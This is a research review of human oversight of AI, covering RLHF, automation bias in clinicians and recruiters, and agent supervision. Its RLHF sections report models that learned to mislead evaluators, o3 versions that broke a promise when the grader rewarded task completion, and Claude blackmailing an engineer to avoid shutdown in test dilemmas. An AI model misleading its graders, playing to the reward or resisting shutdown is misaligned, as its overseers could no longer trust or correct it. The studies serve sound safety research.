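In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, taught a computer to drive in a racing game. Half the participants could only demonstrate with a game controller. The other half could also give instructions such as "slow down before turns". A language model turned the instructions into a small program that specified what the computer should pay attention to while driving, and the demonstrations set that program's numerical values. Everyone could test the computer's driving and continue teaching until satisfied.

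On the training track, both groups' drivers reached similar speeds, about 50 on the study's scale. The group that gave instructions used 44% less demonstration data, and its drivers were about 8 points faster on new tracks and about 11 points faster when the researchers added random errors to the steering and pedals. That group took 36 minutes on average and the other took 28, but the difference could be due to chance.

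People did not foresee the advantage on new tracks; the two groups had similar expectations of how their drivers would do there. As in the classifier experiments, the teachers could direct the learner but had trouble judging how it would do on cases they hadn't seen. The system also took its numbers entirely from the demonstrations, so if someone said "go fast" while driving slowly, it learned to treat that slow speed as fast.

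Instructions help because a demonstration doesn't show why the person acted as they did. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 20 non-programmers wore mixed-reality headsets and taught football tactics by acting them out while explaining them. For example, a player might lure a defender to one side, then pass or shoot depending on whether the defender follows. The spoken explanation supplies that condition. The system wrote a program from the recording, showed the program's logic as a diagram, and performed the tactic while narrating it. Participants could then correct the program by acting and explaining again. Their corrections brought the programs closer to what they had intended, and they found the system easy to use.

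### Conditions behind the successes

In most of these experiments, the person could see a failure as it happened, such as a memory card missing its slot. The effects of teaching were visible within minutes or hours, so when a correction didn't work, the person made another. Most of the people supervising physical robots were researchers or trained operators with one machine to watch.

HIL-SERL also avoided the long, uneventful monitoring that worried Bainbridge. The robot failed often at first, which kept the operator busy, and training ended soon after it stopped failing. Its results are weak evidence of whether someone would notice a rare mistake after months of watching a reliable robot. *UniIntervene++* moves the operator closer to that kind of monitoring, because it trains a second program to decide when and how to correct the robot and keeps the person on the loop as a safety backstop.

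During HIL-SERL's training, Luo and colleagues added a safeguard besides the operator for tasks that involved contact. They put a controller with built-in limits between the learning program and the arm, so that the robot could try random movements safely. If the operator reacted late, the result was therefore more likely to be a failed attempt than a damaged motherboard.

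## Experiments with language models trained on human judgement

An operator can see when a robot fails to get a memory card into its slot, but a wrong answer from a language model can look just like a right one. Developers train these models partly on people's judgements of their answers, so people control what a model learns only as far as they can tell good answers from ones that only seem good.

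### From choices to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies to text a method that Christiano and colleagues had used with clips of game-playing agents. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of outputs, then train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. The difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B:

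P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose the forum's system drafts two warnings to an offender, and the reward model scores the polite draft 2 and the curt one 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts about a 73% chance that the moderator will pick the polite draft. If she does, training widens the gap slightly. If she picks the curt one, training narrows the gap, and the adjustment is about 2.7 times as large because that choice was less expected. Scores of 102 and 101 would lead to the same prediction, so a high score means only that people would probably prefer that answer to the alternatives.

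*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, which was built to continue a piece of text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked sets of four to nine of the model's answers to other prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained the reward model on the comparisons from all the rankings, then trained the language model on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model instead of a person to score its answers. A penalty for differing too much from the version that imitated the contractors made it harder for the language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

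The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so human comparisons were more effective at directing the model than a hundredfold increase in size. When an answer was supposed to use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

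It is less clear whose intentions InstructGPT learned. Ouyang and colleagues say they fitted it to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to human values in general. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, and they often had to guess what the customer who wrote a prompt had wanted. Other contractors, who supplied no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much, so it had not simply learned the original group's quirks. But the researchers still measured success mainly by which answer people preferred, and that measure can't distinguish correct answers from those that only seem correct.

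### Approval without correctness

If the moderator likes warnings that cite a forum rule but never checks the rule, a model can earn her approval by citing one that doesn't exist. Flattery can earn approval too, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how far people's approval of a model's output can diverge from its correctness. They tested two small language models, each before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program, and could run it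 and write their own tests. The evaluators were not told which version of a model they were judging, and they earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. Their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests available.

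| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Catch rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 59.0%, 34.9% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 53.3%, 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 70.4%, 52.1% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The rate at which evaluators caught errors fell by 18 to 24 points on problems that both versions of a model got wrong. In the first case, evaluators did worse than chance.

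The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not stopped trying. But the programs had become harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on testing, and wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. In one example, the later program passed all the student's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the earlier one failed the student's first test but passed 58% of the full set. On the reading questions, the trained model made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

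When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the gap between the reward and the real goal, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The experiment used models with about seven billion parameters and hurried evaluators, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger models or experts with more time. The programming reward also only approximated human judgement, though it matched individual evaluators' judgements almost as closely as they matched each other's.

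The result matters for detecting a model's faults as well as for directing it. A developer who spot-checks a model is another human evaluator, and may see progress where there is none. Automated checks may also fail. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own programming model.

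### Learning what the grader rewards

The models in that experiment could mislead people without representing a grader, because training favoured whatever got approval. A more capable model may learn that something is grading it, work out what the grader rewards and act on that. Such a model is hard to tell from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

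In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate what a grader rewards from what a model's developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The grader was an automated process, not a person. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.

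The researchers then gave each copy a coding task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

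The late version could be very honest, but this depended on what it had learned about the grader. In the right-hand column, it kept its promise even though, according to the documents, the leadership preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

Breaking a promise is a morally significant choice, so Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial ones, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or the leadership, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. When the conflict did not involve the grader, for example between users and the leadership, which side they favored changed little. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better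 at absorbing documents.

These results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The results do not establish how models behave after safety training or when the grader is a person. But if the same tendency develops under human graders, good behaviour in front of an evaluator will be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and punishing a bad answer might teach the model only what that evaluator dislikes.

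### When correcting takes effort

The people who supply the judgements also take shortcuts. Many annotators now review labels suggested by a model instead of labelling from scratch, and their decisions may train the next model. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on this arrangement with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI system, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

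Half the workers only had to mark wrong figures as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right ones. This small extra effort made people reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared once the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics.

If the moderator had to write a replacement label every time she disagreed with the filter, she might let more threats through and wrongly hide fewer jokes. The forum could then become more dangerous even though her accuracy stayed the same. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections.

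A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no meaningful effect. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect, so a good start did not make people complacent within a ten-item task. Workers who had thought well of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics did. The type of error mattered most. People caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules for choosing a figure, although the rules were on the screen. The experiment had no group that worked unaided, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed accuracy overall.

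Annotators can also leave part of the writing to a language model. In an experiment at OpenAI, contractors reviewed code using a form that already contained a model's draft comments. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contractors commonly kept the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. A review recorded as a person's may therefore be mostly text that a model wrote and the person left unchanged. In this experiment, the researchers had supplied the drafts and could count the changes. If annotators used a model's drafts this way without telling anyone, a developer would be training on a model's judgements while believing them to be human.

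### Critics that help evaluators

The draft comments in that experiment came from CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to point out faults in code. They were meant to help people find errors they would otherwise miss.

OpenAI trained the critic with human feedback too, so it could have learned to write complaints that merely sound convincing. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what the bug was, they could see at once which critiques had found it. Most of the training data came from this procedure.

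CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Those errors were probably among the easier ones, because people had already spotted them. In a harder test, the critics reviewed ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless" and found hundreds of errors, mostly in non-code tasks. This supports the idea that models can find errors that people miss, and shows that such errors had been getting into training.

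The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the person's main contribution was to filter out false alarms. The study is evidence about the quality of reviews. It does not show that better reviews lead to a better-trained model, though this is plausible.

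### Teaching reasons

Critics are meant to improve the judgement of each answer. Another approach is to teach the model the principles behind the judgements, so that training depends less on evaluators getting every case right. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic, mostly on older versions of its Claude models. They gave Claude fictional dilemmas in which it could achieve its goal through wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 chose wrongdoing 22% of the time on average.

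The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting examples with the model that Anthropic used to predict human preferences worked even less well, apparently because that model's ratings were unreliable in these situations. The researchers then generated answers in which the AI took the same action but also explained the values behind its choice. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

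Examples in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice matched that result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did better on a separate, automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour, whereas training on cases like the test had mainly improved the test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had dropped that approach. Training on cases like the test had therefore made the problem harder to detect without removing it.

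This is close to machine teaching, since the teacher supplies explanations as well as approval. But people wrote a constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why, rather than the individual explanations. Claude produced the examples, checked each answer against the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it. Without this checking and rewriting, the advice reduced misbehaviour only to 19%. People's control over the result therefore depends on the constitution's wording and on how Claude interprets it, and they need an independent way to check that interpretation.

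Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that the method would make a model less likely to learn to cheat when flawed rewards in training encourage cheating. They also tested it in a limited set of situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described four other failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

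## Experiments with people checking a model's advice

Once a model is in use, it often recommends a diagnosis, a job candidate or a label, and a person makes the decision. The person controls the outcome only if she notices bad advice (detection) and decides differently (correction). Since 2020, researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well people do this.

### Useful reliance and over-reliance

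In the standard experiment, researchers measure how often people are right alone, how often the model is right alone, and how often people are right with the model's advice. They know the correct answers and make sure some of the advice is wrong, often by writing it themselves.

Suppose the moderator judges 100 messages, then sees the filter's verdict on each and may change her mind. Alone, she judges 75 correctly and the filter judges 80 correctly. They agree on 65 messages, five of them wrongly, so the advice can make a difference only on the other 35. Adopting the filter's verdict is useful reliance on the 20 of those that the filter gets right, and over-reliance on the 15 that she gets right. The table compares two moderators who rely equally well on good advice but treat bad advice differently.

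| Messages judged correctly | Sceptical moderator | Trusting moderator |
|---|---|---|
| She and the filter agreed and were right | 60 | 60 |
| She adopted the filter's correct verdict (20 chances) | 14 | 14 |
| She kept her own correct verdict (15 chances) | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 86 | 77 |

Both moderators are more accurate with the filter than without it. But the trusting moderator is less accurate than the filter alone, so letting the filter decide would be more accurate. Only the sceptical moderator achieves complementarity, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. She stops 12 of the filter's 20 errors, a catch rate of 60%, compared with 15% for the trusting moderator.

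Many experiments show people the advice from the start, which makes over-reliance harder to measure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainees in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. This count includes mistakes the trainees would have made unaided.

### Do people and models do better together?

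*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people did much better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

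The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at both of two tasks, which used the same interface. People telling fake hotel reviews from real ones scored 55% alone and 69% with advice, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice, though they did not test this.

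The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but that gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

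These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, and by October 2026 it had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. As in the experiments with older AI, people did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons because most of the experiments didn't measure the AI alone, so they cannot show whether the person added anything. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

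An average loss in accuracy undermines the assumption that adding a person automatically makes a system more accurate. There may still be reasons to keep a person in the loop, such as a legal requirement or a difference between the AI's goals and those of the people it affects. A score on a laboratory task does not account for these reasons.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

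This study compares mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes readings without AI, though for a different task. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there.

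| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly with a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear without AI | The same scans rated clear when AI marked a false aneurysm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies. The most experienced readers of brain scans were not swayed at all, though each percentage for the scans is based on only 30 readings. With mammograms, even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers did almost as well as experts, so a hospital that tested its readers only on such cases would not learn who could catch an error.

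### Doctors who could have learned that the AI was wrong

Some faults in a model's advice show up only across many cases. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a fault. They recruited 223 doctors online for two experiments and asked them to treat 60 fictitious patients who had a rare disease with a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but both groups responded identically. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

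In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others, which left many patients without a treatment that would have helped them. On a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

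In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The doctors had the evidence they needed. At these rates, a typical doctor in the second experiment treated 11 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive and saw about eight recover. The doctor left the other 19 untreated and saw about 13 recover, roughly the same proportion. But the doctor left only six or seven of the patients labelled highly sensitive untreated, too few for a good comparison. The label had influenced the evidence the doctor collected for judging it. The moderator could make a similar mistake if the filter marked some members as high-risk. She would read their messages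 more closely, find more violations and conclude that the marks were accurate.

No group of doctors worked without labels, so the experiments can't show how much the AI contributed to the belief that a useless drug worked. People often form such beliefs without AI when most patients recover anyway. The gap between the two groups of patients is better evidence of the AI's influence, because the groups differed only in their label. Vinas and colleagues concede that following the AI may have been sensible at first, since nobody could know anything about an invented disease. That defence is weaker for the ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing all 60 patients.

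### Accurate advice and effort

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that better advice can lead to worse decisions because it gives people less reason to check it. In his model, a recruiter who makes the effort to check always reaches the right decision, but the effort is as bad for her as a fixed fraction of a mistake, say 0.1. If the advice has a 15% chance of being wrong, checking is worthwhile and she is always right. If the chance falls to 8%, checking is no longer worth the effort, so she follows the advice and her accuracy drops from 100% to 92%.

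To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how each applicant had scored on a maths test. He randomly assigned the recruiters to one of three AI advisers or to none, and told those with an adviser how accurate it was.

| Adviser | Adviser's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
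|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect predictions | 100% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application than those with the better one. The difference in their accuracy could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the statistical evidence for this difference was borderline.

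The table also fits the paper's title less well than it first seems to. Recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI, so accurate advice did not clearly make them lazier. The weaker AI made people work harder, perhaps because they were trying to tell when it was wrong.

Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, that the better AI's recommendations alone would have been right 85% of the time, but recruiters lowered accuracy to 74% by overriding them. Even recruiters with perfect predictions, who knew that the advice was almost never wrong, rejected enough of it to make mistakes in 15% of cases. The model assumes that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Collins also doubts that the difference between the weaker and the better AI would replicate, partly because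 the descriptions that recruiters read differed only in a few words and a percentage.

On this evidence, giving people worse advice to keep them alert is a poor remedy. The recruiters accepted some wrong advice, but they also rejected a good deal of right advice. Being more alert helps people catch wrong advice but can also make them reject more of the right advice.

### Explanations

If the filter highlights the words that led to its verdict, the moderator might see when its reasons make no sense. By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people spotted deceptive reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone scored 87%.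 When the AI is that much more accurate, an explanation that merely persuades people to agree with it will look helpful.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that people would not improve their accuracy by always agreeing with it. Across three tasks, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a written argument.

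People with AI did better than either people or AI alone in every condition, which shows that complementarity is possible. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy beyond showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. For example, a beer review might open with praise and end in disappointment. If the AI calls it positive and highlights the first sentence, a reader may not read the rest. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both verdicts reduced this problem but didn't raise overall accuracy.

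Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), using a different task in which a simulated AI helped people solve mazes. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier than solving the problem.

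The two results are compatible. Anyone can spot mistakes in a route drawn through a maze by looking for where it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but the reader must still read the rest to know whether the verdict is right. By this reasoning, highlighting "kill" in a message would do little to help the moderator. A link to the song that the message quotes would help her more, because she could check the verdict in seconds.

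The pooled evidence on explanations is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but this gain was relative to people working alone and does not show that explanations helped people reject wrong advice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface rule that makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them record their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such rules reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

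Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the idea with an AI that became less accurate during the experiment. They asked 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers said that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it correctly classified only nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's advice before answering. The other half answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice.

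Average accuracy with advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants were less accurate than the AI in the first block but more accurate than it in the other three, so they were catching some of its errors. They were still less accurate in those three blocks than people were before seeing any advice.

Answering first did not help overall, and in the last block the group that did so scored lower, at 52% compared with 65%. All the advice in that block was wrong, so these scores are also the percentages of errors caught. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have caught about half of them, and anyone who realised the advice was wrong could have scored 100% by doing the opposite. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, though the number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

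The group that answered first formed good judgements and then abandoned them, which shows that cognitive forcing can make people produce an independent answer without making them keep it. The group's accuracy before seeing the advice did not decline significantly over the four blocks, but its confidence did, and faster than its trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people who had heard about the 96% took each disagreement as a sign of their own mistakes.

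A hospital that recorded how often its doctors' first answers differed from the AI's would have seen disagreements increase from block to block, even if no single doctor noticed. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers should monitor for such changes instead of leaving this to doctors treating patients under time pressure.

The study doesn't refute the earlier result. It was small, its AI failed unusually fast, and the blocks always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, which may have confused people as well as warning them. Still, the study shows that answering first is not a dependable safeguard against a system that used to work well.

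### Asking people only where they are needed

Another remedy is deferral, in which the system decides most cases itself and passes the rest to people, so nobody has to overrule its advice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that a system can also average the answers of people and AI.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested confidence-based deferral on 1,886 questions covering factual knowledge, reasoning about long texts and spotting deception. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions. The researchers dropped one set of questions that was too easy for the model, used part of the rest to tune the routing rules and tested the rules on the remaining 952.

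The model was right 68.9% of the time, and people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination of the two was right 69.3% of the time. That is only 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone, or about four questions, and the study was far too small to rule out chance.

On 8.9% of the questions, the model was wrong and people were right, so a perfect routing rule would have reached almost 78% accuracy. The actual rule could not identify those questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. For the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. As a result, the combined systems used the model's answer at least 93% of the time.

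The deception questions were also where people could help most. On one set, people scored 83% and the model 82%, but the two tended to make different mistakes. People recognised con artists' tricks, while the model recognised technical threats. A system that consulted people only when the model was unsure would miss much of what they could contribute.

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions on which the model was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. In a second method, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people were given the parts on which it was unsure. This helped with some searches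 and long texts but not with deception, because the model split up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and left out whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously, which was what people had to judge.

The participants had no special expertise, and a stronger model might have better or worse judgement of its own errors. Jain and colleagues had more success, achieving complementarity on questions of factual accuracy by combining routing with assistance designed for the task. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study that combined diagnoses from medical professionals and five AI models on more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups did best, and the approach worked particularly well for open-ended questions. The professionals had not seen the AI's diagnoses, so wrong advice could not lead them to make the same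 mistake.

### Experts with real stakes

None of these experiments put a patient at risk. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20, and nobody had to work with the people they selected. A doctor who could harm someone might check a model's advice more carefully. She might also defer to it more, if she thought following an approved system would be easier to defend than overruling it. Laboratory results can't show which effect is stronger.

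Experiments also remove much of what experts use to catch errors. Participants in the heart-sound study knew little more about each patient than age group and sex, and could not examine the patient or order another test. Vinas and colleagues invented a disease so that no doctor could rely on medical knowledge. This isolates the effect of the advice, but it may exaggerate how often doctors would accept a wrong recommendation about a disease they know. However, participants did one task in a quiet room, without the interruptions and fatigue of a hospital shift, so they may have caught more errors than they would at work.

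The rate of errors is harder to make realistic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. Researchers need frequent errors to measure their effect in a short session. If one suggestion in a hundred had been wrong, each radiologist would have had to read about 1,200 mammograms to see 12 errors. But errors every few minutes give people a chance to become suspicious, and people who see only one a week may have stopped checking the suggestions.

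## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge a series of actions, rather than one answer as when checking a model's diagnosis. She never asked for many of these actions, and some of them she never sees. Suppose the moderator tells an agent to remove abandoned accounts from the forum. The agent has to decide how many months of inactivity make an account abandoned, whether to write to the owners first, and what to do with their old messages. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) calls the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the goal-plan-execution gap.

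People try to manage this gap at several stages. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the usual tools for this. A plan preview shows the intended steps before anything consequential happens. Step confirmation makes the agent wait for approval before an irreversible, ambiguous or unusual action. Takeover lets the person interrupt and redirect the agent.

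### Reviewing the plan

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, in which the person reads a short plan before the agent has done any damage. But those strategies did not improve people's chances of intervening successfully as much once a problematic action was visible.

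Plan review therefore helped people direct the agent more than it helped them correct it. Participants' comments suggested that this was because intervening depended on recognising when their judgement was needed, as well as on having a way to step in. The moderator might strike "delete their old messages" from the agent's plan but approve "find inactive accounts" because it looks harmless. She could do so without realising that the agent will count members who read the forum every day but never post as inactive.

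In an earlier experiment, reported in *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

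| Share of tasks completed correctly | Agent acts without approval | Person approves or corrects each action |
|---|---|---|
| Person cannot edit the plan | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

Neither editing the plan nor approving individual steps had a reliable effect on average, because each helped on some tasks but had no effect or did harm on others. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out and failed every time. When people could edit the plan, the agent succeeded in 10 to 13% of cases. But in an alarm-setting task, the original plan was correct, and editing lowered success from 95% to 75% among people who had no control over the later steps. Approving steps helped most with planning a trip to Japan, where it raised success from 6% to 23%. The plan was sound, but the agent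 often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request.

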